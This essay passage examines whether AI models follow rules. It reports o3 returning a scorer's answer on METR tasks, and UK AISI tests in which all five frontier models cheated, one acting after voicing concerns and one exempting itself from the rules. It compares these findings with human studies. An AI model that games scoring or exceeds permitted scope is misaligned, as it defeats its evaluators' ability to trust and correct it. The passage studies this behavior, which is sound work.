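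Its explanations were nevertheless fairly candid. In a comment on one solution, o3 wrote that the program would "simply return" the scorer's answer. METR also read samples of o3's private reasoning that a filter had flagged, and found that they closely matched what it wrote openly. The reasons it gave fitted its actions, but both conflicted with the rule it claimed to follow. The question about GPT-4o's legalistic decisions and the judges who never mentioned sympathy was instead whether the written reasons were the real ones.

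Newer models have done similar things. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published results from tests of models' hacking skills. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when asked about it afterward, they called it wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

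These two failures call for different remedies. GPT-5.6 Sol applied the rule correctly and then ignored it. Claude Mythos Preview's exceptions resemble the waiter's decision to admit a guide dog, but they happened to help it finish its own task. A model that can reason about what a rule is for can also find reasons to exempt itself. One could test for this by offering the same exception when it would make the task harder.

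METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, though it hadn't measured how often each model cheated. Even a low rate of cheating wouldn't show whether a model was following the rule or had learned to avoid the particular tricks that its developers penalized. METR warned that penalizing detectable cheating may teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

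### How people compare

The people who tried METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw that either. METR suspects that people might have behaved more like the models without those easier options.

In other settings, people break rules they accept. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports an experiment in which people assigned two tasks, one pleasant and one dull, to themselves and a stranger. Most took the pleasant task, though few said afterward that this was the moral thing to do. When the researchers offered a coin and suggested that tossing it would be fair, about half tossed it, and nearly all of those still assigned themselves the pleasant task.

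The reasons people give are also unreliable, even when they aren't defending a mistake. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. If giving false reasons showed that a model wasn't following a rule, it would show the same about people.

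People's statements about a rule are therefore not enough to show that it guides them either. Their behavior when something brings the rule to mind is more informative. In a later experiment by Batson and colleagues, people who tossed the coin while facing a mirror took the pleasant task only about half the time, as expected from a fair coin. But telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect.
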